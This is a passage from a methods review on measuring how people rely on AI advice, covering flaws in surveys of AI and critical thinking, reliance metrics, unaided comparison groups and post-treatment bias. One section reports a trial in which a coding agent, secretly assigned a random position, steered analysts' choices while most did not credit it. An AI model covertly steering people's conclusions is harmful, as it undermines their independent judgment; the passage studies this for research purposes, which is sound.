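|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy hard thinking | 30 | 70 | 80% |
| Do not enjoy it | 70 | 30 | 40% |

Of the 100 heavy users, 52 check facts (24 who enjoy thinking and 28 others), compared with 68 of the 100 light users (56 who enjoy thinking and 12 others). A survey that did not ask about enjoyment of thinking would show that heavy users are 16 percentage points less likely to check facts. If the researchers had measured this trait well, they could have compared employees who were alike in it, and the gap would have disappeared. But they can adjust only for traits they thought to measure.

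Differences in who chooses to take part can also create a correlation that does not exist in the population. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of heavy AI users who check facts, heavy users who do not, light users who check and light users who do not, so that use and checking are unrelated. An invitation to a survey about AI and critical thinking appeals most to heavy users who don't check and worry about it, and to light users who check and are proud of it. If 20% of these two groups respond and 10% of the other two, a third of the heavy users in the survey check facts, compared with two thirds of the light users. Recruiting a larger sample in the same way would make the estimate more precise but leave it just as biased.

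### Three surveys of AI and critical thinking

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, makes the broadest claim of the three, that AI use harms critical thinking, partly because people hand mental work over to devices (cognitive offloading). The survey had 666 valid participants in the United Kingdom, recruited through social media. Of these, 48.5% had doctorates, so the sample was far from typical of the population. Gerlich defends the sample by calculating that 384 people would have been enough, but that calculation is valid only for a random sample.

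Participants answered 23 questions, most of them on six-point scales. Gerlich describes the critical-thinking questions as drawing on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people solve problems. But the published questionnaire contains no problems to solve. Participants instead rated themselves on eight items, such as how often they compare sources and how confident they are that they can recognise fake news. These ratings may reflect modesty or self-image as much as skill.

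Four of the eight questions also mention AI, for example how often people question the motives behind information from AI tools. It is unclear how someone who hardly uses AI should answer these. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) argues that AI use needs its own measure of critical thinking, because general tests miss difficulties such as fluent but inaccurate output. That may be right, but a score that mixes questions about AI with general ones cannot show that AI weakens thinking in general. The questions on offloading have the opposite problem, because they ask about search engines, smartphones and digital devices but never mention AI.

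Gerlich also reports inconsistent numbers. The correlation between AI use and critical thinking is −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. For AI use and offloading, the two figures are 0.89 and 0.72. Gerlich also used a random forest, a machine-learning method, to predict critical-thinking scores. The model accounted for 37% of the variation, but only about 12% in cross-validation, which tests predictions on data the model wasn't trained on.

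In September 2025, the journal published a correction because the table for "deep thinking activities", such as reading books or solving puzzles, had duplicated the table for critical thinking. *Correction* (Gerlich, 2025) supplies a new table and states that the conclusions are unaffected. However, the new table's figures for education match those in the critical-thinking table to two decimal places, although the two tables are supposed to cover different outcomes, so at least one of them is probably still wrong. Gerlich also presents the critical-thinking table as a comparison of people with different levels of AI use, but it has no row for AI use.

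The new table implies that education accounts for 86% of the variation in deep-thinking activities, which would be extraordinarily high for a single self-rated question. The article's second test of the same link uses ranks instead of raw scores and implies about 2%.

The survey does support the narrower conclusion that participants who reported more AI use tended to rate themselves as less careful with information. The size of that link is uncertain, and its cause is unknown. Age is an obvious confounder, because younger participants used AI more and had lower scores. Gerlich writes that the main regression controls for demographic variables, but the published coefficients include one for education but none for age. In follow-up interviews with 50 participants, some said they felt they were losing the ability to think critically. These interviews are not independent evidence, because they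 rely on the same people's impressions of themselves. Gerlich acknowledges the dependence on self-reports and suggests experiments that would vary AI use.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked about specific tasks instead of general habits. They recruited 319 people online, all of whom used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each participant described three tasks, and 936 of these examples were usable. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically, and rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do it and in their own. They reported critical thinking in 555 of the usable examples (59%).

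Each additional point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. At that rate, a 60% chance of critical thinking would fall to about 43%. Confidence in one's own ability was associated with more critical thinking. General trust in AI had no clear association once the model included these task-specific ratings, which fits the weak link between general trust and behaviour in other studies.

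The link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking may partly reflect how easy the tasks were. People have more confidence in AI on simple tasks, which also call for less critical thinking. One participant, who used ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, wrote that critical thinking "didn't feel relevant" to such a simple task. Lee and colleagues controlled for the type of task but not for its difficulty or importance. Workers who think less about easy tasks might be using their time sensibly. Thinking less critically could also raise confidence in AI, because people rated their confidence after the task, and those who had not looked for errors had found none that would lower it.

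Comparing tasks done by the same worker would at least rule out confounding by stable differences between workers, such as how careful they are. The study's model gives each worker a separate baseline, but its estimates still combine differences between workers with differences between tasks done by the same worker.

Lee and colleagues also asked whether AI had changed the effort of six mental activities. People reported less effort in 55% of examples for evaluating ideas and in 79% for organising and summarising them. Lee and colleagues offer four explanations: people may have thought as much as before but with support, handed the thinking to the AI, thought less, or confused effort in general with the effort of critical thinking. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It has no group that worked without AI, so people were comparing their effort with what they imagined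 the task would otherwise have taken.

Other descriptions of the study often left out these limits. The headline of Berger's *Fortune* article, *AI might already be warping our brains* (2025), attributes to the study a warning that AI may leave critical thinking "atrophied and unprepared". Lee and colleagues use those words in their introduction to summarise Bainbridge's older argument that automation deprives workers of practice, but they did not measure any loss of ability. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that the study linked frequent AI use to a decrease in mental effort, but all respondents used AI at least weekly and the models did not include frequency of use. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking*, summarise the correlations correctly, then write of confidence's "effect" on critical engagement. By contrast, *Understanding, Protecting,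 and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), the synthesis of a research workshop, treats the causal question as still open.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent survey and has the most elaborate statistics. It surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. In a single questionnaire that took seven to ten minutes, students rated their habits of thought, their trust in AI and their use of it, all on the same five-point scale. Students who trusted AI more reported using it more (a coefficient of 0.64). Those who used it more reported less reflection (−0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need to understand why things work (−0.21). The coefficients for trust and reflection are large.

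Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that common-method bias "was not a concern", because in Harman's test one factor explained only 26.6% of the variation, and a second check found little overlap among the variables. Neither result can rule out the bias. Their data offer some support for Spector, since critical thinking and the need for understanding hardly overlap (0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1) even though the questions had the same format. But trust in AI and reflection on coursework overlap by 0.84. Taken at face value, this means a student's attitude to a tool accounts for about 70% of the variation in how much the student reflects. That is implausibly high, and influences on how students answered the questions probably contributed to it.

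The results also contain reporting errors. The coefficient for the need for understanding is −0.21, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.34, which looks like a lost minus sign. The indirect effect of trust on reflection is −0.39, which also falls outside its interval of −0.54 to −0.45, but a lost minus sign cannot explain that error.

### Why the arrows do not show direction

Choudhuri and colleagues analysed their data with a structural-equation model, a set of regression equations estimated together. Their diagram of the model has arrows running from trust to use, and from use to habits of thought. But the researchers choose the direction of the arrows before they analyse the data, and the model then estimates how strong each relationship is, assuming those directions are right.

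For trust, use and reflection alone, three causal explanations fit the correlations equally well. The first is that trust increases use and use reduces reflection. The correlation between trust and reflection should then be the product of the two coefficients, 0.64 × −0.66, or about −0.42. The second is that both effects run the other way, so students who reflect little use AI more, and students who use AI more come to trust it. The third is that use both raises trust and lowers reflection. The second and third explanations also predict −0.42, but the three have different practical consequences. If the second were true, discouraging AI use would do nothing for students' reflection.

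Choudhuri and colleagues report that their model fits the data well and predicts the answers of students held back from the analysis. These checks are useful, but a model with the causal order reversed could pass them too, because reports of heavy AI use can predict low reflection whichever comes first. The same problem applies to the finding that trust works almost entirely through use, which researchers call full mediation. In a survey taken at one moment, this finding describes a pattern of correlations, not a sequence of events, and mediation claims need care even in experiments.

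The causal direction in this study comes from theory. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that people avoid mental effort when they can, so repeated use of AI could turn into a habit of not thinking. The theory may well be right, but the survey does not test it against the alternatives. They write in their limitations section that they report associations rather than causation, but elsewhere they write that trust "affected" students' engagement and suggest a "cognitive debt cycle" in which AI use weakens thinking, which leads to more AI use. The survey supports the claim that students who reported more trust and use also reported less engagement. It contains no evidence of a cycle, which would require measurements at several points in time.

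### What better data can add

A panel study measures the same people repeatedly. If researchers asked students about AI use and reflection every month, they could compare the months when a student used AI more with the months when the same student used it less. Stable traits, such as enjoyment of thinking or a habit of agreeing with everything, could not explain the difference. If AI use regularly rose before reflection fell, rather than after, reverse causation would also become less likely. But a panel cannot rule out causes that change over time. In an exam month, a student may use more AI and reflect less because of the same deadlines.

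Logs record what workers did, such as whether they opened a source, edited an AI draft or sent it unchanged, so researchers don't have to rely on workers' memory. This removes much of the common-method bias, particularly if both AI use and checking are measured from logs. Confounding remains, since hurried workers will still use AI more and open fewer sources. Logs also miss thinking that leaves no trace. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses AI output unedited may have considered it carefully and decided that it needed no changes.

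When researchers have only a survey, a sensitivity analysis can show how strong an omitted influence would have to be to explain the result. In the simplest case, the correlation that a trait creates between two things is the product of its correlations with each. Gerlich's lower figure of −0.49 could arise without any effect of AI if a trait had a correlation of −0.7 with reported AI use and 0.7 with self-rated critical thinking. A single trait is unlikely to correlate that strongly with both. But if the wish to look good contributed −0.24, which is possible given the average share of variance due to method in questionnaires, the trait would need correlations of only −0.5 and 0.5 to explain the rest.

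## Measuring reliance from decisions: the missing comparison with unaided judgment

Recording people's decisions avoids most of the problems of questionnaires, because nobody has to describe their own behaviour. But a person's decision can match an AI system's output even if they didn't rely on it. A radiologist who gives the same rating as her AI system may have deferred to it, or she may have reached that rating on her own. To tell which, researchers need to know what she would have decided without the system, and several common measures of reliance omit that comparison.

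### The measures

Suppose the radiologist rates 100 mammograms as harmless or suspicious. For each image, she gives a first answer alone, sees the AI system's rating and then gives a final answer. Whenever the system agrees with her first answer, she keeps it.

| | Her first answer is right | Her first answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 images) | 60 | 20, and she switches on 8 |
| AI wrong (20 images) | 12, and she switches on 3 | 8 |

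She and the system disagree at first on 32 images, and she switches to its rating on 11 of them. Researchers could summarise her behaviour in at least five ways. The last column shows how many of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used each measure.

| Measure | Formula | Her score | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI ÷ all decisions | 79 ÷ 100 = 79% | 8 |
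| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 11 ÷ 32 = 34% | 8 |
| Share of wrong advice followed | Final answers that match wrong output ÷ all wrong outputs | 11 ÷ 20 = 55% | 13 (as "over-reliance") |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right output ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI right | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the AI wrong | 9 ÷ 12 = 75% | 9 |

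An agreement rate of 79% overstates her reliance, because her first answers already matched the system's ratings on 68 images. Similarly, she ends up with the system's wrong answer on 11 images, but she had made the same mistake alone on 8 of them. The two relative measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid this problem by leaving out every case where the person and the AI agreed at first. They work best as a pair, because someone who follows all of the AI's advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who ignores all of it scores the reverse.

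For numerical estimates, researchers can use the *weight of advice*, which is the distance a person moves divided by the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If a doctor puts the chance of cancer at 20%, the AI puts it at 60% and the doctor settles on 30%, the weight is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the doctor adopted it completely. Only one of the 22 studies used this measure. (The appendix to the review prints the fraction upside down, and its formula for relative self-reliance has the same top and bottom, so it would always equal 1.)

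The word "overreliance" can refer to different measures. The radiologist's rate is 55% if overreliance means the share of wrong outputs she ended up agreeing with. It is 25% if it counts only the 12 images where the output was wrong and her first answer was right, because she switched to the wrong answer on 3 of them. The formula in the review's appendix divides those 3 switches by all 32 initial disagreements, which gives 9%. Readers comparing rates of overreliance across studies therefore need to check the denominators.

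### Answering first or answering once

In 20 of the 22 studies, people answered before they saw the AI's output and could revise afterwards. In four, people answered once, with the output in front of them. Some studies used both designs. The switch rate, the weight of advice and the two relative measures require a first answer. If people answer only once, researchers can calculate accuracy, the agreement rate and the share of wrong advice followed, but they can't tell whose answers the output changed.

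A first answer records the same person's unaided judgment on the same case. The radiologist gave the system's wrong answer on 8 of 20 images before she saw it and on 11 of 20 afterwards. This increase of 15 percentage points is a better estimate of the system's influence than 55%, but it is still imperfect because people sometimes change their minds on a second look without any advice. A control group that answers twice without AI output would show how often this happens. People who know that help is coming may also give a careless first answer, which would exaggerate how much the help improved their decisions.

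Answering first can also change reliance. Someone who has already formed a view has something to compare the output with, but may also be reluctant to abandon it. Designers sometimes use this effect deliberately, as a form of cognitive forcing. Fogliato and colleagues tested it in 2021 by asking laypeople to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw a computer's prediction with the question, and others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who answered first followed the computer at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at choosing which predictions to follow.

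An experiment in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice measures reliance under that condition, so its result may not apply to a hospital where the AI's rating appears beside the image from the start. Measures that count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's have a further weakness, because an intervention can change which cases those are.

### What the unaided arm adds

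An unaided arm shows how often people would give the AI's answer without seeing it. Suppose an AI system is wrong on some of an experiment's cases, and 40% of the people who see its output on those cases give the same wrong answer. If 30% of the people in an unaided arm also give that answer, the output accounts for only 10 of the 40 percentage points, or a quarter of the apparent harm.

People and AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed 10 datasets with more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. Each dataset included judgments by people who had seen no AI advice. They selected cases where the AI was wrong and one of these unaided people was right, then checked what a second unaided person had answered. The second person gave the same wrong answer as the AI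 53% of the time. A researcher who counted agreement with wrong AI output as reliance would therefore record a lot of reliance among people who had never seen the output.

Comparison with the unaided judgments also shows how the advice changed accuracy. Berger and colleagues' figures imply that advice lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was wrong and raised it by 5 to 6 points when the AI was right. Since the AI was right on 77% of cases, the net effect was a gain of about 3 points.

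Now suppose that a training course lowers the share of aided people who give the wrong answer from 40% to 32%. It would be natural to conclude that the course reduced overreliance. But the course may have made people better at the task itself. If it also lowers the unaided rate from 30% to 22%, the influence of the AI's output has not changed:

| | No AI output | AI output | Influence of the output |
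|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Course | 22% | 32% | 10 points |

As before, U, A and I are the averages for people who decide unaided, with AI output, and with both AI output and the intervention. Let V be the average for people who get the intervention but no AI output. The influence of the output is A − U without the intervention and I − V with it. The intervention changes that influence by

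(I − V) − (A − U) = (I − A) − (V − U)

Here that is (32 − 40) − (22 − 30), which is zero. Most studies of interventions report only I − A, which here is a drop of 8 points. That equals the change in influence only if V = U, meaning the intervention doesn't change the unaided rate. If the course had left that rate at 30%, the influence of the output would have dropped from 10 points to 2, and the claim about reliance would have been right.

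Researchers can find out by randomly assigning people to the four cells of the table, a two-by-two design. Testing interventions such as training and forced delays requires all four groups, but testing explanations and confidence displays does not.

A hospital might be happy with the course either way, since its staff make fewer mistakes, but what it should do next depends on why they improved. If the course improves diagnosis in general, staff who don't use AI should take it too, and the hospital still has to deal with the 10 points of harm from wrong AI output.

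The two-by-two design needs about four times as many participants as a two-group study to reach the same precision. Its estimate combines four averages instead of two, which about doubles the variance when the groups are the same size. Each of the four groups would therefore need about twice as many people, so a study with 200 participants would need about 800. An answer-first design needs fewer people, because the answers participants give before seeing the AI output can serve as the data on unaided judgment. This works only if the intervention comes before the first answer and people take that answer seriously.

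Raees and Papangelis estimate that about five of 22 studies measured AI's effect on accuracy compared with no advice. Fewer may have had a separate unaided group, because the formula in the appendix counts answers that people corrected after seeing advice. A study can measure those corrections without a separate group by having participants answer before they see the advice.

### Sound advice against faulty advice

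*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan that had no unaided arm. The trial compared sound advice from ChatGPT with advice that contained planted errors on three of six cases. The faulty advice lowered diagnostic reasoning scores by an adjusted 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians who received it ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those who received sound advice.

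Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, these differences measure the effect of replacing sound advice with faulty advice in half the cases. The effect was large even though the physicians had training in AI and could use their usual reference sources. It is relevant to anyone deciding how much to pay for a more accurate model.

A hospital deciding whether to offer ChatGPT at all needs a different comparison. The unadjusted scores, 84.9% and 73.3%, differ by 11.6 points across six cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those three was about 23 points. This gap is the sum of two quantities:

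(score with sound advice − unaided score) + (unaided score − score with faulty advice)

The first is a benefit that physicians lost when the advice was faulty, and the second is harm relative to having no AI. The trial measures the sum but not the split, which depends on how physicians would have scored alone:

| Unaided score on the three cases | Benefit lost | Harm relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
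| 62% | 23 points | 0 points |
| 75% | 10 points | 13 points |
| 85% | 0 points | 23 points |

The trial's results fit every row equally well. In the last row, sound advice doesn't help the physicians, and faulty advice accounts for the whole difference in scores. According to the trial's abstract, erroneous recommendations degrade performance "by inducing automation bias". Performance was worse than with sound advice, but the design can't show that automation bias was the cause, because a physician who would have missed the diagnosis anyway lowers the score as much as one who abandoned a correct diagnosis to follow ChatGPT.

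A third group of physicians, using only their usual reference sources, would have shown how well physicians score without AI advice. Even then, the estimate of net benefit or harm would apply only to advice that is wrong half the time. To estimate the effect of real advice, researchers would have to weight the results from the sound and faulty cases by how often the model actually makes such errors.

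### How much people follow and what they follow

Comparing people's AI-assisted decisions with their unaided judgment shows how much AI output changes their decisions, but not why they lose accuracy. They may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or follow it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these two losses by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's own answer and the AI's, and picks the one more likely to be right.

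Suppose a radiologist and an AI system rate another 100 mammograms. They agree on 60 and are right on 50 of those. They disagree on the other 40. Of these, 20 show tiny calcium deposits, and the AI is right on 18 of them. The other 20 show dense tissue, and the AI is right on 6. Since there are only two possible answers, the radiologist is right on every disagreement the AI gets wrong.

Always following the AI would give 50 + 18 + 6 = 74 right answers, and always following the radiologist would give 50 + 2 + 14 = 66. The better of these, 74, is the *baseline*. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the calcium deposits and the radiologist on the dense tissue, which gives 50 + 18 + 14 = 82, the *benchmark*. Combining the two could therefore add at most 8 right answers to the baseline.

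The real radiologist sides with the AI on 30 of the 40 disagreements, whereas the ideal decision-maker does so on 20. She can't tell which kind of image suits the AI, so she follows it on 15 of each. On average, she gets 14 of the calcium images and 8 of the dense-tissue images right, for a total of 72. If she had to follow the AI 30 times but chose the best 30, she would get 78 right. Her shortfall of 10 therefore has two parts:

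- **Reliance loss** is 82 − 78 = 4, the cost of following the AI too often.
- **Discrimination loss** is 78 − 72 = 6, the cost of following it on the wrong images.

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 8 answers that combining could add, which gives 0.5 and 0.75. The total exceeds 1 because she does worse than the baseline and would have done better by always following the AI.

Suppose a warning makes her more sceptical, and she follows the AI on 20 disagreements, the ideal number. If she still can't tell the two kinds apart, she follows it on 10 of each and gets only 70 right. Her reliance loss is zero, but her discrimination loss has grown to 12, and she makes more mistakes than before. An intervention can thus bring overall reliance to the ideal level and still reduce accuracy.

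When Guo and colleagues applied the framework to earlier experiments, their conclusions differed from the original ones. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law-school admission test with AI help. Explanations did not improve people's performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made them rely too much on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their shortfall in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

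Another reanalysis covered a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right on 87% of the reviews and unaided people on 51%, barely better than chance. Even an ideal decision-maker would gain almost nothing by adding the human answers to the AI's, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI do better together.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a unique text, because nobody can observe how often the AI is right on many identical cases. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound on the benchmark, in which the ideal decision-maker in effect knows the right answer, so they probably overstate the discrimination loss. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower bound, and reached the same conclusions. They also acknowledge that an intervention aimed at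 one loss will probably affect the other.

Berger and colleagues separate general willingness from discrimination in another way, using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise. They start from the cases on which a person at first disagrees with the AI. The hit rate is the share of right outputs that the person then follows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person follows. Two formulas turn these rates into separate scores:

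discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell right output from wrong, and a positive c means they tend to reject output of either kind. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they followed 34% of its right outputs and 20% of its wrong ones across the 10 datasets. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling right output from wrong and reluctant to change their answers.

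A warning could make people more reluctant to follow the AI's advice without improving their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell right advice from wrong. If d′ stayed at 0.43 and the hit rate fell from 34% to 25%, the false-alarm rate would fall from 20% to about 13.5%, so people would follow about a third less wrong advice. But because the AI was usually more accurate than the people in these datasets, the warning would probably have increased their errors overall. To claim that an intervention improves discrimination, a study has to report how often people followed right outputs as well as wrong ones.

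### When the recorded answer is doubtful

Both frameworks depend on knowing which answers are right. Guerdan and colleagues object that the recorded ground truth may be a poor proxy for what experts are judging. In the re-arrest experiment, for example, a model trained on Pennsylvania sentencing records predicted whether a person would be re-arrested within three years. A judge deciding on a sentence may care more about whether the person will commit a serious crime. Arrest records miss crimes that the police never discover, and they depend on where the police patrol.

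Suppose a judge overrules a high-risk prediction because the defendant lives in a heavily policed district. If the police later arrest the defendant for something minor, a study would score the judge as wrong and the model as right. It would then report underreliance, or poor discrimination between correct and incorrect predictions, although the judge may have assessed the danger correctly. Random errors in the records would mostly add noise to the results. Errors that the model has learned from the same records are worse, because they make the model look more accurate than it is and an expert who disagrees with it look less accurate.

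The objection applies to some studies more than others. The laypeople in that experiment had to predict re-arrest, so it was right to score them against it, even if that standard can't support conclusions about judges. The objection is much weaker when a biopsy is used to determine whether a lesion was cancerous. But for many professional decisions, such as which statistical method to use, experts may have several defensible options, and no record could show which is right.

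### Giving advice at random

Researchers can still measure the AI's influence when no answer is correct, by randomly choosing which option it recommends. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes such a trial by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic recruited 50 professional analysts who specialise in estimating causal effects. The analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to work out whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or discontinue an advisory service for its members.

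The analysts faced four open-ended choices on the way to a recommendation, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs.
- They could adjust for differences between farms directly, or compare changes over time (a method called difference-in-differences).
- They could assess the effect for all member farms or only for those enrolled in the service.
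- They could weight farms by production or count each farm equally.

A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to falsify data and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

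In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices. A coin toss decided which option the agent favoured, so we can work out how often analysts would have agreed with it anyway, even without an unaided arm. Suppose 60% of analysts working alone would choose yield per hectare over the alternative. The agent favours yield per hectare for a random half of them and the alternative for the other half, so the analysts' own preferences would match the agent's in ½ × 60% + ½ × 40% = 50% of cases. The result is 50% whatever share of analysts would choose yield per hectare. The agent therefore raised agreement by 36 points on average. The paper reports an effect of 72 points because it compares analysts whose agent favoured one option with analysts whose agent favoured the other. If 86% follow the agent in each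 group, 86% choose the first option in one group and 14% in the other.

The agent also influenced analysts who had already taken a side, who were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when it favoured the other option than when it agreed with them. Its effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain, at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). But the final recommendation depends on the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four analytical choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

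The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of this influence. Most of what they recalled about their decisions was accurate, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The trial supports this more firmly than the surveys could, because the coin toss lets us measure the influence itself. However, an analyst who gives a reason without naming its source may still remember the source. The analysts had to justify their choices, and an argument can be good regardless of who made it first. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

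Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake and the 86% does not measure overreliance. An analyst with no strong preference could reasonably accept the agent's suggestion to save time. The trial therefore cannot show how often these analysts would accept a wrong suggestion, which they might have more reason to resist. It also involved only one task and one agent, which had instructions to argue for one side. An agent that laid out both options neutrally might have less influence. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the safeguard against choosing an analysis to suit the results.

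The coin toss also can't show whether the analysts would have done better work alone. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The report does not describe random assignment to work with or without AI, so the two groups of analysts may have differed in other ways. If AI did cause the gap in quality, an agent can greatly improve an analysis while also steering its conclusion.

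That combination could mislead organisations that ask several analysts for independent opinions. Suppose two analysts, working alone, are each equally likely to choose either of two defensible methods. They will pick the same one half the time. If both use agents that prefer the same method, and each analyst follows that preference 86% of the time, they will agree in about 76% of cases. Their agreement would look like stronger evidence for the method, although much of it would come from their agents' shared preference.

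## How randomised experiments on reliance can still mislead

Randomisation makes two groups alike only at the time of assignment. If researchers then analyse only some of the cases, or if people change during the experiment, the comparison may no longer measure the effect of the intervention. Experiments on reliance are prone to both problems because people usually make many decisions in a row and researchers often analyse only some of them.

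### Selection after assignment

Many analyses keep only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The switch rate and the two relative measures of reliance do this. Raees and Papangelis also found five studies that report accuracy after an initial disagreement, which selects cases in the same way. This selection is harmless if the intervention starts after the first answer, but an earlier intervention can change which cases remain in the analysis.

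Suppose each person in a control group disagrees with an AI system on 40 cases, and the system is right on all of them. People switch to the system's answer on 80% of the 20 easy cases and 40% of the 20 hard ones. A second group first takes a short course that teaches them to get the easy cases right on their own.

| | Easy disagreements | Hard disagreements | Switches | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
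| Control | 20 | 20 | 16 + 8 = 24 | 60% |
| Course | 0 | 20 | 8 | 40% |

People respond to advice on each case just as they would have without the course. The switch rate falls only because the easy cases are no longer counted, which makes it look as if the course led people to dismiss good advice. People who took the course also make fewer mistakes in the end, 12 instead of 16, because they no longer get four of the easy cases wrong. A course that taught the hard cases instead would raise the switch rate to 80%, again without changing how anyone responds to advice.

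An analysis might compare only people or cases that are alike in something that happens after assignment, such as whether the first answer disagrees with the AI. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), this comparison generally has no causal meaning unless that factor would have been the same with and without the treatment.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, call this error post-treatment bias. They reviewed 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals and found that 35 selected on, or adjusted for, something the treatment could have affected.

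Their own experiment shows how large the bias can be. About 1,200 people read a short biography of a Colorado judge, and half of them also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This sentence lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. Yet it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among participants who placed themselves close to her politically, and to lower it by 0.46 among the others. The sentence had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it. The analysis therefore compared different kinds of people.

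Checking that both groups have about the same number of disagreements doesn't solve the problem. A small study can easily miss a difference, and even when the numbers are equal, the disagreements may involve different cases in each group.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) avoids one form of this bias but not another. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. Acceptance can be measured only when advice is given, so withholding it on hard cases would have left an easier set of decisions to measure. Wolczynski and colleagues prevented this by withholding advice at random. However, they report, as exploratory evidence, that withholding advice made self-perceived experts accept more of the advice that would have improved their decisions. That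 analysis keeps only decisions on which the participant's own answer was wrong. After the first few decisions, the two groups had had different experiences, which could have affected their own answers and therefore which decisions were kept.

The best remedy is to start the intervention after people give their first answer, for example by showing them the AI's advice with or without an explanation. Explanations on early cases can still change people's first answers on later ones, so the safest analysis uses only each person's first case. A training course can't start after the first answer, so researchers studying one need the two-by-two design with unaided groups. They should compare final answers on all cases, separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

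Berger and colleagues used a related method for datasets in which people answered only once. For each case, they measured the share of an unaided group that disagreed with the AI, then calculated how far advice moved the average answer. Whether a case counts therefore doesn't depend on any individual's first answer.

### Carryover from earlier cases

A radiologist's response to AI output on her 200th mammogram may depend on the 199 before it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that describe this carryover. For the 200th image, they are:

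- **The global effect** compares having AI on every image so far with never having it.
- **The immediate effect** compares having AI for the first time on this image with never having it.
- **The habituation effect** compares having AI on every image so far with having it for the first time on this one.
- **The skilling effect** compares losing AI on this image, after having it on all the earlier ones, with never having it.

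The global effect equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect:

(always − never) = (first time now − never) + (always − first time now)

The two parts can have opposite signs. Suppose researchers could observe radiologists' accuracy on the 200th image under all four histories:

| AI on images 1 to 199 | AI on image 200 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 80% |
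| Yes | Yes | 66% |
| Yes | No | 62% |

The immediate effect is +10 percentage points and the habituation effect is −14, so the global effect is −4. A short trial with new users would support adopting a system that leaves radiologists worse off after 200 images. The skilling effect is −8, which means they have also become worse at working without the system.

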